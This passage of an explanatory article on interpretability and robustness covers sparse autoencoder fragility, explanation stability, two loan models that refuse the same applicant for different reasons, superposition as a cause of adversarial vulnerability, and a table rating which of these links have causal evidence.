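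Sparse autoencoders provide a clearer example of a fault. In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) found that tiny changes to a text could alter the concepts an autoencoder detected without notably affecting the language model activations it was meant to explain. The fault was therefore probably in the explanation.

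A stable explanation is not necessarily faithful. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that robust interpretations should help researchers find faithful ones. But *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) notes that the most stable explanation is one that never changes, which is useless. Stability is therefore a sensible target only when explanations are also tested for faithfulness.

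A robust model can make some explanations more stable. SmoothGrad averages the model's gradients at many noisy copies of an input. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves that SmoothGrad's instability is at most G/(2σ), where G is the model's steepest gradient and σ is the amount of noise, so a model with a smaller G has a lower limit. *Don't Lie to Me!* (2022) proves a similar limit for another method. More noise also lowers SmoothGrad's limit, but averaging over a wider area can make an explanation less faithful to the input being explained.

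### Two accurate models, two reasons

Even a stable and faithful explanation depends on which model the lender happened to choose. Suppose two models each predict repayment correctly for 74 of 100 past borrowers. Model A refuses anyone whose debts exceed 40 per cent of their income, and model B refuses anyone who earns less than £42,000. Both refuse an applicant who earns £40,000 and owes £18,000, but model A does so because of the applicant's debts and model B because of their income.

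Model A rejects the application because of debt, and would approve it if the debt fell to £16,000. Model B rejects it because of income, so paying off the whole debt would change nothing. Raising the income to £42,000 would lead to approval under B but not A, because the debt would still be 43 per cent of income. Each explanation is faithful to its model, but advice based on one model fails under the other.

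The models can also disagree about whom to refuse. They disagree whenever exactly one is wrong, so with 26 errors each, they could disagree on up to 52 of the 100 borrowers. If the applicant's debts were £15,000, A would approve the loan and B would refuse it.

A lender that retrains its model needs to keep a copy of the old one to explain the decisions it made. The lender also needs to be careful when advising applicants, because someone who spends a year paying off debt may then be assessed by a retrained model that gives more weight to income.

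*What Makes a Good Explanation?* includes changes to a model's parameters among the changes to which an explanation should not be too sensitive. This makes sense if the changes barely affect what the model computes. But models A and B compute different things, so a method that gave the same reason for both would be wrong about at least one. Saliency maps that stay the same after researchers randomise a network's parameters have the same fault.

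### Superposition and adversarial examples

Research on models' internal workings suggests another link, because superposition may make models easier to attack. In the earlier example, a layer with two neurons represented Texas, rabbits and legal terms as overlapping directions. If only Texas is present, with strength 1, the activations are (1, 0) and the reading for Texas is 1. An attacker who adds rabbits and legal terms, each with strength 0.5, changes the activations to (0.5, 0). The reading for Texas falls to 0.5, and the other two readings are negative, so ReLU sets them to zero. In a large network, an attacker could combine many much smaller overlaps.

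Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested this in small artificial networks and found that superposition can cause vulnerability. Attacks found by gradient descent had a similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with those calculated from the overlaps, where 1 is a perfect match and random changes score 0. When the networks had enough dimensions to keep every class separate, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples.

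How much superposition matters in ordinary networks is less clear. Stevinson and colleagues forced image classifiers to represent the ten CIFAR-10 categories in a few dimensions, then compared each attack's side effects on other categories with those predicted from the overlaps between category representations. The correlation was 0.89 with two dimensions but only 0.16 with ten. The two-dimensional network also classified poorly, with 58.7 per cent accuracy compared with 89.3. They conclude that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary.

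If superposition makes models vulnerable, we might expect adversarial training to reduce it. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, found that it did so in toy networks. They also found that sparse autoencoders reconstructed the activations of ResNet-18 image classifiers more accurately when the classifiers had been adversarially trained, and they interpret this as a sign of less superposition. They could not change superposition directly in these larger networks, so they could not test whether it caused the vulnerability.

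Elimadi (*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, 2026) repeated the toy experiment and connected it to fragile features. Elimadi made 70 of the 100 features much weaker than the rest, so that an attacker could easily overwhelm them. Adversarially trained networks dropped exactly those 70, even in settings where ordinary networks dropped none. However, weakness is a crude measure of fragility, and Elimadi tested only four settings, all from a range where adversarial training was already known to make networks drop more features.

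Adversarial training does not always reduce the number of features a network represents. Bereska and colleagues estimated this number in several kinds of image network and found that adversarial training as much as doubled it on tasks with two categories but cut it by up to 60 per cent on tasks with ten. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the number fell by up to half in early layers and rose up to fourfold in late ones. Larger networks tended to gain features and smaller ones to lose them. Less superposition therefore cannot fully explain why robust models seem easier to interpret. These estimates also depend on sparse autoencoders, which may not recover a network's true features.

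### Using internal knowledge to repair models

Understanding a model can help people make it more reliable. Doctors could find and remove the asthma term in the pneumonia model because the model was readable. Results with neural networks are mixed. *Beyond Interpretability* (2024) trained simple classifiers on features from image networks, with some pictures deliberately mislabelled. When 90 per cent of labels were wrong, switching to sparse autoencoder features raised accuracy from 35.7 to 39.1 per cent on CIFAR-100 and from 34.4 to 45.9 per cent on a 100-category version of ImageNet. When all labels were correct, the switch lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

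This advantage may not extend to language models. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested autoencoders on language models under conditions that included wrong labels and distribution shift. Simpler methods found misleading patterns in data about as well as the autoencoders, which had at first seemed promising for this task. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) reports that a new way of training autoencoders improved results on unfamiliar data in two small language models, but this does not show an advantage over the simpler methods.

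Researchers can also intervene while a model is learning. Concept ablation fine-tuning (2025) removes chosen concepts from a model's activations during further training, so that the model cannot learn to rely on them. Removing a concept such as dark staining in tissue slides would also prevent any legitimate use of it. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) instead tries to block only the misleading association and leave the concept available. It also finds the concept without labels, which would help with shortcuts that nobody has thought of.

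### Which links are causal

For several of these links, researchers have changed one property and seen the other change as a result, but mostly in narrow settings.

| Link | Evidence | Where it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training makes gradients more readable | Causal | Image models, up to a point |
| Training for readable gradients increases robustness | Causal | Image classifiers |
| Less sensitive models have more stable explanations | Mathematical proof | Certain explanation methods |
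| Superposition makes models vulnerable | Causal in toy networks, a correlation in image classifiers | Mainly networks with little room |
| Adversarial training reduces superposition | Causal, but sometimes the reverse happens | Toy networks and some image networks |
| Autoencoder features help models cope with wrong labels | Causal in one set of image experiments | Not clearly in language models |

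None of these experiments shows that making a language model resist jailbreaks or hidden instructions also makes it easier to explain. Results from small changes to pixels are weak evidence about attacks on text. A developer who needs both properties in a language model should therefore test for each separately.
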